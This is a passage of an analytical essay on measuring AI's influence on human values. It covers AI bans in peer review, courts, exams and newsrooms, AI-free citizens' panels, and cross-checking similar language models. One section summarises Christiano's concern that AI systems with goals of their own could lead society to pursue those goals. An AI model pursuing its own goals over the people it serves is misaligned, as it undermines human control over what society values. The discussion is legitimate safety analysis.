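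For a study of AI's influence, I would expect this to be worth more than a ban that a quarter of people ignore.

ICLR's organisers can read these originals but the authors can't, so researchers would need permission to study them. A reviewer could also consult a chatbot first and write the "original" afterwards. ICLR treats this as misrepresentation, but it would be hard to prove.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, ban AI from the review of grant applications. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) requires reviewers to sign an agreement that they won't use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, with possible exceptions for people who need accessibility tools. The stated reason is confidentiality, since nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores an applicant's ideas. The National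 Science Foundation (NSF) has the same concern, but its *Notice to Research Community* is narrower and forbids reviewers to upload proposals to "non-approved" AI tools. If a funder ran a model on its own secure computers, most of the confidentiality argument would no longer apply, and the funder might drop its ban.

PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of papers, takes one of the mildest approaches. Sansing (2026) writes in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site expects people to write the reviews but doesn't want to be punitive, even though some reviews appear to contain undeclared AI writing.

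### Courts

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala became the first in India to issue a policy on AI. The policy bars the state's district judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. Judges and staff may use only approved tools, and violations can lead to disciplinary action. The policy also requires audits of AI use, according to Universidad de los Andes' summary, *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*.

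The High Court of Gujarat followed with a policy that comes closer to protecting values than any other rule discussed here. The text, published by the Indian legal site TaxGuru, describes justice as the work of "accountable human beings driven by conscience and values". It bans AI from weighing arguments, assessing witnesses, summarising testimony, and deciding on bail or sentences. But it lets judges use AI to find and analyse earlier judgments, improve the wording of a draft, and produce an outline for a judgment, provided that they review and rewrite it. ICML prohibited AI outlines even under its permissive policy. Because Gujarat allows these uses, researchers could not safely treat the court's judgments as free of AI.

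India may soon have national rules on AI in courts. In June 2026, the Supreme Court invited comments on a draft covering all courts and tribunals, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). One clause would bar courts from reaching an outcome through AI "alone", which would still permit a good deal of assistance. Another would forbid using AI to reach judgments or sentences or to decide whether a witness is credible.

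England has guidance for judges instead of a ban. The October 2025 version accepts AI for tasks such as summarising documents, advises against it for legal research and analysis, and leaves judges personally responsible for what they sign. The law is much stricter with jurors. Under the Juries Act 1974, a juror who researches a case during the trial can go to prison for up to two years. The Act counts asking a question and searching the internet as research, so it presumably covers asking a chatbot.

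Juries would be an attractive reference for ordinary moral judgement because each has 12 people summoned at random. But the same Act makes it a crime to reveal what jurors said in the jury room, so researchers could study only the verdicts, not the reasoning behind them. Researchers could instead show a filmed trial to mock juries and give only some of the juries a chatbot.

Courts mostly discover AI use when it produces errors. A state tax officer in Gujarat admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent judgments (Thyagarajan, *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*). In June 2026, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh warned judges against relying on unverified AI research (Verma, 2026, *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*). But a judge could ask a chatbot which sibling has the better claim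 to a house and then write the judgment unaided, leaving no invented case to reveal the AI use. There appears to be no published estimate of how often this happens.

### Exams

Exam boards can watch people work, which conferences and courts mostly can't. The London-based Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) began offering exams at home during the pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that nearly all candidates would have to return to exam centres from March 2026, because cheating methods were advancing faster than its safeguards.

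In British schools, students who submit AI-written coursework as their own commit malpractice under the rules of the exam boards' Joint Council for Qualifications, and the boards can disqualify them. Teachers have to confirm that the work is the student's own. Some American universities have gone back to handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of exam booklets known as "blue books" at the University of California, Berkeley had risen by about 80 percent in two years.

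AI use is hard to detect in unsupervised exams. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams at the University of Reading under the names of invented students. The markers, who had not been told, missed 94 percent of them, and the AI's answers scored higher on average than those of real students. The Guardian counted about 7,000 proven cases of AI cheating at British universities in 2023–24, or about 5 for every 1,000 students. Given how many AI-written answers the Reading markers missed, the proven cases are probably a small part of the total.

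Supervised exams could also supply evidence on values. In England, many 16-year-olds take an exam in religious studies that asks them to argue for and against a statement on a subject such as euthanasia and then reach a conclusion. If exam boards kept a random sample of answers each year, researchers could track which arguments teenagers use without access to a chatbot. The answers might not reflect students' own values, because students write what they think will earn marks and may have learned the arguments from a chatbot beforehand.

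### Newsrooms

News organisations rarely ban AI altogether. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 not to use generative AI to create publishable content, and to treat anything it produced as unvetted source material. In 2025 the New York Times approved several AI tools for its journalists but told them not to use AI to draft or significantly revise an article, according to the news site Semafor. Editors who enforce these rules mostly have to trust what reporters tell them.

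Unions can also restrict AI through contracts. Politico's contract with its journalists' union required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would substantially affect their work, and to ensure human oversight of AI in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products, one that summarised live political events and one that wrote reports for subscribers. The contract protects jobs and editorial standards, and Politico can still use AI if it follows the agreed procedure.

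Compliance with these bans seems poor where it has been checked. Wired prohibited AI-written articles, but in 2025 it withdrew an article that a freelancer had fabricated, apparently with AI. The newspaper study by Russell and colleagues found AI text in about 9 percent of articles, and almost none of it was disclosed.

### Why exam bans work best

| | Main purpose | Detecting a breach | Penalty | Staying power |
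|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Confidentiality, independent judgement | Hard, since reviewers work alone | Loss of the reviewer's own papers | Weak, with rules changing yearly |
| Courts | Accountability, fair trials | Hard, unless AI invents a case | Discipline for judges, prison for jurors | Strong for verdicts, weaker for drafting |
| Supervised exams | Fair measurement of skill | Fairly easy | Lost marks or disqualification | Strong while unaided skill matters |
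| Newsrooms | Accuracy, trust, jobs | Hard | Withdrawn articles, dismissal, arbitration | Weak where AI saves money |

Severe penalties don't make up for poor detection. ICML's reviewers risked their own papers, which may have taken a year to write, and more than a fifth still admitted using a model. Detection is easier in an exam hall, where an invigilator can see a phone without special technology. A researcher who wants judgements free of AI would therefore do better with one supervised afternoon session than with a month of unsupervised work at home.

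The forecasts in the last column are guesses, but peer review rules have already loosened at one conference and tightened at another. ICML relaxed its total ban between 2025 and 2026. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allowed AI help with language in 2025 but banned it in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. Newsroom bans face the most commercial pressure, especially as some employers begin requiring staff to use AI.

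### What people bring into the AI-free room

Most of these bans would achieve their aims even if AI had changed everyone's values. An exam board wants to know whether a candidate can prepare accounts unaided, regardless of whether a chatbot taught them how. The NIH want to protect an applicant's ideas. Neither has reason to ask whether AI has changed what a person thinks is fair or important.

The limits these bans set are therefore poorly suited to a study of values. Several allow people to polish wording with AI, for instance, although in experiments people who wrote with an opinionated assistant came to share some of its opinions. Some reviewers noticed a similar effect. One told Kim and colleagues that he or she may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

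A ban on AI during a task also doesn't undo the effects of earlier AI use, and the trial that took chatbots away for two weeks has the same limitation. Suppose researchers randomly split a group of AI users in half. One half answers in a room without AI and scores 70 on the ageing-parents index, while the other answers with a chatbot open and scores 71. The comparison shows an effect of 1 point and misses the 6 points that earlier AI use had already added to both halves' scores.

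The same is true of ICML's 940 papers. Reviewers under both policies were machine-learning researchers, most of whom probably use language models throughout the week. If this use has led the whole field to prefer a certain kind of paper, both groups will share that preference and their scores will match.

Researchers could look for this slower influence by asking today's reviewers to score, without AI, papers that ICML reviewed in 2021. Any change in the scores would show that standards had changed, but better methods and new fashions would also change them. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need reviewers who had avoided AI since then. They could start with the 2,726 who preferred Policy A, though people who prefer to review without AI may still use it to write code.

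## AI-free deliberation by randomly chosen citizens

Reviewers who prefer to work without AI are volunteers from a single profession. A panel chosen by lot could include bus drivers and retired nurses who would never volunteer for a study of AI. Such panels, which researchers call mini-publics, include citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. Organisers could keep AI out of the room for a few days, so they would not have to find a community that avoids it.

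### How the procedure works

Deliberative polls, the yardstick in *DeliberationBench*, go back to the political scientist James Fishkin, who introduced them in the 1990s. Participants don't have to agree on anything. An AI-free version could run as follows:

1. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population.
2. They hold a second lottery among the people who accept, a step that *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes as standard. They can weight it so that the panel matches the population in age, education and region.
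3. Participants answer a survey before they see any material.
4. They read a briefing that people wrote without AI and that a committee with opposing views checked for balance.
5. Organisers collect phones, smartwatches and laptops.
6. Participants talk in groups of about a dozen, each with a human moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another.
7. They answer the same survey again, in private. A control group answers both surveys without attending.

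The fourth step may be the hardest, because the experts and the briefing's writers may use chatbots in their own work. The writers could rely on sources from before 2022, but they would then have little information about recent events. Going without phones is a smaller problem for participants, because groups at Fishkin's polls can send questions to neutral fact checkers during the event.

Meeting online is cheaper, but organisers cannot collect phones from people at home. They would also have to switch off the language software that Stanford's online platform uses to suggest neglected arguments to quiet participants. A Finnish trial randomly assigned people to meet in person, on Zoom with human moderators, or on the Stanford platform without human moderators. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that opinions shifted by similar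 amounts in all three groups. Panels that meet in person to keep AI out should therefore get results similar to those of online panels.

### What the lottery leaves unsolved

With a lottery, a person's reasons for avoiding AI no longer decide whether they belong to the group. But most people decline the invitation. For the Finnish trial, organisers drew a random sample of 30,000 people, and 671 took part, or about 2 percent, as Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*

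If half the population used chatbots, and 3 percent of users but only 1.5 percent of non-users accepted the invitation, non-users would make up a third of those who accepted. The second lottery can restore the balance if the reply form includes a question about chatbot use, but it can't correct for traits the form doesn't cover, such as enjoying an argument.

Like the bans in exams and peer review, the lottery does nothing about earlier AI use. If half the population uses chatbots, about half of a representative panel will be chatbot users.

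### What happened in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with 844 people who answered the same questions but did not attend. The research organisation NORC recruited both groups from its standing survey panel. Dennis, Costanzo and Dutwin (2020), of NORC, put the response rate for joining that panel at 34 percent. The overall acceptance rate must have been lower, since some panel members will have turned down the trip to Dallas.

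Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans had started far apart, and on 20 of the 26 they ended significantly closer together. These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
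| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while the control group's views hardly changed. The control group had not agreed to travel, so it might have differed from the participants in other ways. But the two groups started with similar political knowledge on most of the questions.

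All this happened three years before ChatGPT. If researchers held an AI-free deliberation weekend today and compared the participants with AI users who had stayed at home, they could easily mistake the effects of deliberation for the effects of avoiding AI. To isolate the effects of avoiding AI, they would need to have both groups deliberate, one with AI and one without.

The changes in Dallas also faded. For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later and found that the participants' policy views had moved most of the way back, with no clear lasting effect compared with the control group. The weekend may still have affected voting. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points and the control group by 4, a gap the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.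 Fishkin and colleagues argue that the fading doesn't matter for public consultation, which aims to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. The same applies to a reference for values, provided that researchers record the answers before participants go home.

Older deliberations could also serve as a baseline. Gelauff and colleagues list about 20 events with at least 100 participants that took place before ChatGPT's release. Where transcripts survive, researchers could repeat an event with the same briefing and questions and compare how people argue now with how they argued then. They would still have to separate AI's influence from the effects of other changes since.

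### What juries show about insulation

If participants get their phones back at bedtime, they can ask a chatbot about the day's discussion. Courts have a similar problem with news coverage, so they sequester the jury in a few famous trials. Officers house the jurors in a hotel, supervise their calls and visits, and keep news about the case away from them.

Sequestering citizens while they deliberate is expensive. In 2013, a Florida sheriff's office spent about $33,000 sequestering the six jurors in George Zimmerman's murder trial for 22 nights, or $250 per juror per night. At that rate, a panel of 500 would cost $375,000 for three nights and $3.75 million for thirty, not including any pay.

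Long isolation is also hard on people. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial were sequestered for 265 days in 1995. The judge dismissed ten of the original 24 jurors and alternates, for reasons ranging from undisclosed personal history to strain. At one point, most of the others refused to come to court because he had reassigned some of their guards. The final jury deliberated for less than four hours before reaching a verdict.

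Sequestration limits what jurors see during a trial but can't erase what they saw beforehand. Simpson's jurors had already lived through months of coverage. It is hard to tell whether sequestration changes verdicts, because judges mostly reserve it for cases that are unusual in other ways. New York, the last state to require it for juries deliberating on serious crimes, dropped the requirement in 2001.

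A weekend panel could use something milder. Organisers could lock up phones overnight and provide a landline for calls home.

### Christiano's case for shielding reflection

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued for insulation on a much larger scale. His essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021) distinguishes deliberation, which includes thinking about what we want, learning from one another and resolving disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition favours whatever wins, so it pushes people to adopt the ideologies that spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first. Christiano expects competition to speed up as AI systems take part in it, and fears that it will change people's values in ways they don't want.

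Christiano suggests letting competition continue while preventing it from affecting people's deliberation about what they want. Pausing competition until they had worked this out would mean halting military rivalry and much economic development. At present, people can shield their deliberation from competition only to a limited extent, because years of competing change them. With AI systems they could trust to earn money and keep them safe, they could spend their own time reflecting. But if the systems had goals of their own, society might end up pursuing those goals instead.

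Christiano's proposal therefore depends on AI, and people could even delegate to an AI whose judgment they trusted more than their own. Banning phones from the room would not satisfy him if, for example, an oil company had written the briefing.

He also sees risks in the idea. People can both learn from and manipulate each other by talking, so no shield can keep out all persuasion. Competition also eliminates some groups whose thinking has gone badly wrong, as selection does in Hanson's account of cultures. In the comments, Christiano considers the more pessimistic view that almost every group would go wrong without competition, but sees little evidence for widespread, permanent backsliding.

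A well-run weekend would meet part of this standard. The participants' income doesn't depend on their answers, opposing sides have checked the briefing, and nobody has to vote in front of the others. But a weekend is too short to undo AI's earlier influence. If AI's 6-point effect on the ageing-parents index faded as fast as the effects of the persuasive conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 5.5 points would remain after three days and 2.4 after a month. Influence from years of AI use would probably fade more slowly.

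A month would therefore be better in this respect, but far fewer people could leave their jobs and children for that long. Even a month is very short by Christiano's standards, because the moral change he trusts most happens as people gradually refine their norms and raise new generations.

### Experiments that add AI

Recent experiments have mostly brought AI into deliberation. *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes a Finnish assembly on energy consumption in winter 2025 that tried using generative AI to write its statement. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes an assembly in a German municipality where participants could question a chatbot about what the experts had told them. To learn whether AI changes a panel's conclusions, researchers also need panels that don't use it.

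An experiment in Finland in spring 2026 should provide such a comparison. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues divided about 400 students into four groups, according to whether they used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped to combine their viewpoints. One group presumably used AI for neither. The topic was AI in higher education, which complicates the comparison because using a tool can change what people think of it.

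*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text in groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved in similar directions and by almost the same amount in each condition, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot mainly affected when opinions changed. Before the discussion started, 30 percent of the people who had talked to it had changed their answer, compared with 17 percent of those who had watched the video.

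The chatbot groups' discussions also scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than the video groups'. But the same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards its own style of argument. The researchers checked the scores against those from another Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages.

The trial is moderately good evidence that a neutral, questioning chatbot doesn't push people's opinions in a particular direction. Commercial chatbots might, because they answer questions and offer opinions. The participants were also volunteers from an online recruitment site, and those in the other two conditions could have opened a chatbot in another window.

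### Two panels that differ only in AI

A better test would combine the lottery with random assignment. Organisers would invite about 25,000 people. At the Finnish rate, about 560 would take part, and organisers would randomly assign half to an AI-free panel and half to an AI-assisted one. They should not reveal the assignment until people have accepted, because people who dislike AI might otherwise turn down the AI-assisted panel, and enthusiasts might turn down the AI-free one. Both panels would have the same briefing, experts and timetable, and members of both would hand in their phones.

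Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 280 people per panel, if 5 percent of the variation lies between groups of 13. The usual estimate of 175 is too low because people who spend a weekend in the same small group influence one another. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 10,000 per panel.

The organisers also have to decide what the AI does. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes several possible roles, including talking to each participant before the group meets, supplying facts on request and helping a human moderator. If the AI did all three, researchers could not tell which role caused a difference. Giving each participant an ordinary commercial chatbot is probably the simplest way to study the influence of everyday AI use.

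A chatbot would give one panel an extra source of information, because it would add facts and correct false statements, which moderators may not do under the guidelines for deliberative polls. The AI-free panel should therefore have human researchers to answer the same kinds of questions. Otherwise, a difference between the panels might show only that people change their minds when they can look things up.

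Suppose the AI-assisted panel finishes at 68 on the ageing-parents index and the AI-free panel at 62. Unless the difference is due to chance, using the chatbot that weekend raised scores by 6 points among the kind of people who accept such invitations. The low acceptance rate doesn't bias this estimate, because everyone in both panels accepted.

The 6-point difference doesn't show which panel judged better. The chatbot may have explained the cost of care homes more clearly than the human researchers did, or it may have kept bringing up family duty. Organisers could have the panels exchange written reasons on the last morning and then survey everyone again. If the AI-free panel then moved toward 68, better arguments would be a more likely explanation, although the chatbot might only have helped the other panel write more persuasively.

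If both panels finished at 65, researchers could conclude that the chatbot had little average effect that weekend. Earlier AI use could still have changed the values of people on both panels, as it could have with ICML's reviewers. To measure that effect, organisers would have to ask one panel to give up AI for months before the event. Most of the 2 percent who accept an invitation to a weekend event would probably refuse.

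## Using different AI models to check one another

Researchers can compare AI models with one another without asking anybody to give up AI. The hope is that no single set of values will spread to everyone if people rely on many dissimilar models, and that disagreement between the models will show where one of them is shifting its users' values.

Suppose the users of three assistants are otherwise alike, and their scores on the ageing-parents index rise by 14, 10 and 6 points. The first assistant evidently pushes its users' scores 8 points higher than the third does. But this comparison can't show how much of an effect all three have in common. If scores would have risen by 4 points without AI, as in the earlier example, the assistants' effects are 10, 6 and 2 points. If scores would have risen by 10 points anyway, the effects are 4, 0 and −4. The gaps between the assistants are the same in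 both cases, so the method can detect only influences that the models don't share.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

In an algorithmic monoculture, many people rely on the same or similar models, so they can all go wrong at once, just as one disease can kill a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than either recruiter.

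In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a recruiter and an algorithm each rank three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. The recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm's figures are 60, 20 and 20 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the outstanding candidate 80 percent of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses first finds that candidate 50 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter takes a fresh look at the two people left and prefers the outstanding one 65 percent of the time. (This is the 50 percent of cases in which the recruiter ranks that candidate first, plus half of the 30 percent in which the recruiter puts one ordinary candidate higher, since the other firm may already have hired that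 person.) Together the firms succeed 82.5 percent of the time. Each firm's own chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is roughly:

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 41% | 38% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 48% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40 percent chance instead of 41 percent.

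The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, the total quality of the people hired is about 4 percent lower with the algorithm than with recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The harm disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

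With values, the equivalent of the missed candidate might be a consideration that a popular model tends to rank last, such as what an old man loses when he moves away from his friends. If every family consults that model, nobody weighs the question independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such losses could be hard to notice because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

### How often models make the same mistakes

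Tests with known answers give the clearest evidence, because they show whether two models that agree are both right or both wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

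Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer. If the rest are real mistakes, models may become less useful as checks on one another as they improve.

A majority vote doesn't reliably correct errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

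A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent models. If k models are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. The same formula limited a single community to the equivalent of 20 independent people.

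| Number of models | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for at least some tasks. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, the models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. (The 60 percent above is a rate of agreement, so it can't go into the formula.)

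*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a lower correlation, 0.39, among nine models from seven developers that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. By the formula, the nine models count as 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for people was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human judges 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have matched it almost always. Agreement among nine chatbots about a moral question is probably also weaker evidence than it looks.

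### How similar their answers and values are

Most questions about values have no answer key, so researchers measure how similar different models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used a program to score how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 percent, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

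Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ, and that the original study had no human answers for comparison. They found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas passed the study's main threshold for similarity. But the study's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the criticism accounts for only part of the effect.

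*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers from people, using 390 prompts in 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Length may explain part of the gap, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's and the researchers checked the effect of length only for repeated answers from the same model.

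The range of facts that models offer may be growing. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that the diversity of their claims had increased substantially over three years.

There is less evidence that models differ in their values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and counted how often each model chose actions that reflected each of ten values. The profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, while correlations among 47 Americans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The contrast is exaggerated because each person answered only about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000, which makes the human profiles much noisier. The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, so the models may have learned the typical person's priorities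 but lost the variety among people.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 106 models with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. This may be because models can rank values in the usual order but endorse them unusually strongly.

The evidence on politics is more mixed. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss voter questionnaire to 66 models from five countries. On a 100-point scale of agreement, leading models from 19 families averaged 92.3 with one another, while politicians from the same party averaged 88.6. A model's country of origin did not predict its position. But when eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they split. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the proposals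 and Mistral's model on 83 percent, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. Comparing the models only on general policy questions would not have revealed this split.

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether Chinese models have Chinese values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All of them answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, found that models resembled people in the country that produced them. The first study is more convincing because the second tested only four models and, for its main comparison, kept only the statements on which the American and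 Chinese models had disagreed, which makes the two groups look further apart.

Still, individual models have recognisable leanings. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tested eight models in six languages. After the researchers subtracted the judgements that the models shared, each model's remaining pattern correlated across languages at 0.56 on average. Comparing models could therefore reveal these leanings.

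When AI models check one another, they should compare reasons as well as verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another on 91 percent of moral verdicts and people on 88 percent. That difference is fairly small, but the models and the people differed more in the reasons they chose.

### Why models are alike, and what it would cost to change them

Models from different developers are similar partly because they are trained on much of the same web text. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports an excess similarity of 0.43 between models that separate projects trained on the same collection of text. Between those models and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figure was only 0.05 to 0.10. Developers could train on different text, but each model would then have less to learn from and would probably be weaker. A model trained only on text from before chatbots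 would lack current information. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports using different data, but it tested only small, old models because an experiment on the scale of ChatGPT would be too expensive.

Developers also train models on other models' output, a practice known as distillation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale. American developers in turn build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A ban would be hard to enforce, and it would most hurt small developers, who might otherwise add variety but can't afford to train a model from scratch.

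*We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research that traces much of the models' geopolitical bias to the later stage of training, in which people rate answers and developers set rules. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers that reflected different values, and the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

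Hiring more varied raters would not be enough to fix this, because a devout rater can't choose a religious answer if all four answers are secular.

In the same study, researchers found a simple way to improve the choices. When they told a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent. For training, this worked better than collecting ordinary answers from 21 models. Developers would still have to pay raters to compare answers, and the researchers' dataset contains more than 233,000 comparisons. The method also does little for people who use today's models, since most of them ask for one answer and get the usual one.

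### Regional and community-built models

A region or community that built its own model could choose the training text, the raters and the rules. If that model really were different, it would add more to the check than any number of similar models. Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent models, and a hundred more like them would not bring the total above 1.7. Adding just one model whose errors were unrelated to those of the first ten would raise the total to about 2.6, provided that researchers gave its answers enough weight.

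Existing regional models mostly fall short of this. The Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered like Americans, even though China's government requires models to embed socialist values. Davey and colleagues found that Aya, a family of models designed for many languages, gave less varied answers in most of those languages. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports that some national models did worse than foreign models on their own country's language and culture, and that their developers often neglected basic safety standards. Developers with little money often adapt an existing open model, which probably preserves many of that model's values.

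In the five-country study, some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, which suggests some local variety. A community could build on this by writing its own sample answers and paying its own members to rate them, which would cost far less than training a new model. But the result would reflect whoever paid for it and wrote the rules, so a model from a ministry of culture might represent the ministry better than the villages.

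For these models to slow the spread of a single set of values, people would also have to use them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies held 88 percent of the market for business access to language models in late 2025. Researchers could learn something from a community model with only 500 users, but it would protect hardly anyone beyond those users.

### Whether models can replace people as a reference

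The case for relying on models is mostly practical. Researchers could give 20 models the whole World Values Survey overnight and repeat it with every new release, without paying participants $40 a week or losing any who drop out. If developers publish a model openly, researchers can question the same version ten years later, which is impossible with a person. If a company quietly changed its assistant to favour one political party, a comparison with rival assistants might expose the change within days. A reference population could take years to show an effect, and its members couldn't say which company had caused it.

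However, this measures only the models. To find out whether a model has changed people, researchers would still need to survey its users, preferably after randomly assigning people to different models. Even then, they would learn only how the models' effects differ, as with the three assistants at the start.

A larger effective number of independent models doesn't remove this limit. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together across questions, so it ignores an error that is the same on every question. Ten models could have uncorrelated errors, and so count as ten independent models, yet all score everything 6 points too high. Such a shared error is quite plausible, because every major model has learned from people and text that earlier models may already have influenced.

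Some of AI's influence may come from the act of consulting it, whatever it answers. If new parents ask an assistant about a baby's fever at midnight instead of phoning their own mothers, they may come to feel that they need the older generation less, whichever assistant they use. Comparing models with one another would not reveal this, however many models were included, because the relevant comparison is between these parents and parents who still phone their mothers.

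I would therefore use models to decide what to ask people. A survey of a reference population can ask only so many questions, and the first should be those on which models agree with one another but differ from people surveyed before 2022. Researchers need people outside AI's influence to find out whether users have followed the models on these questions. When models disagree, researchers can learn a good deal by comparing the users of different models.

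## Economic and competitive pressure on those who refuse AI

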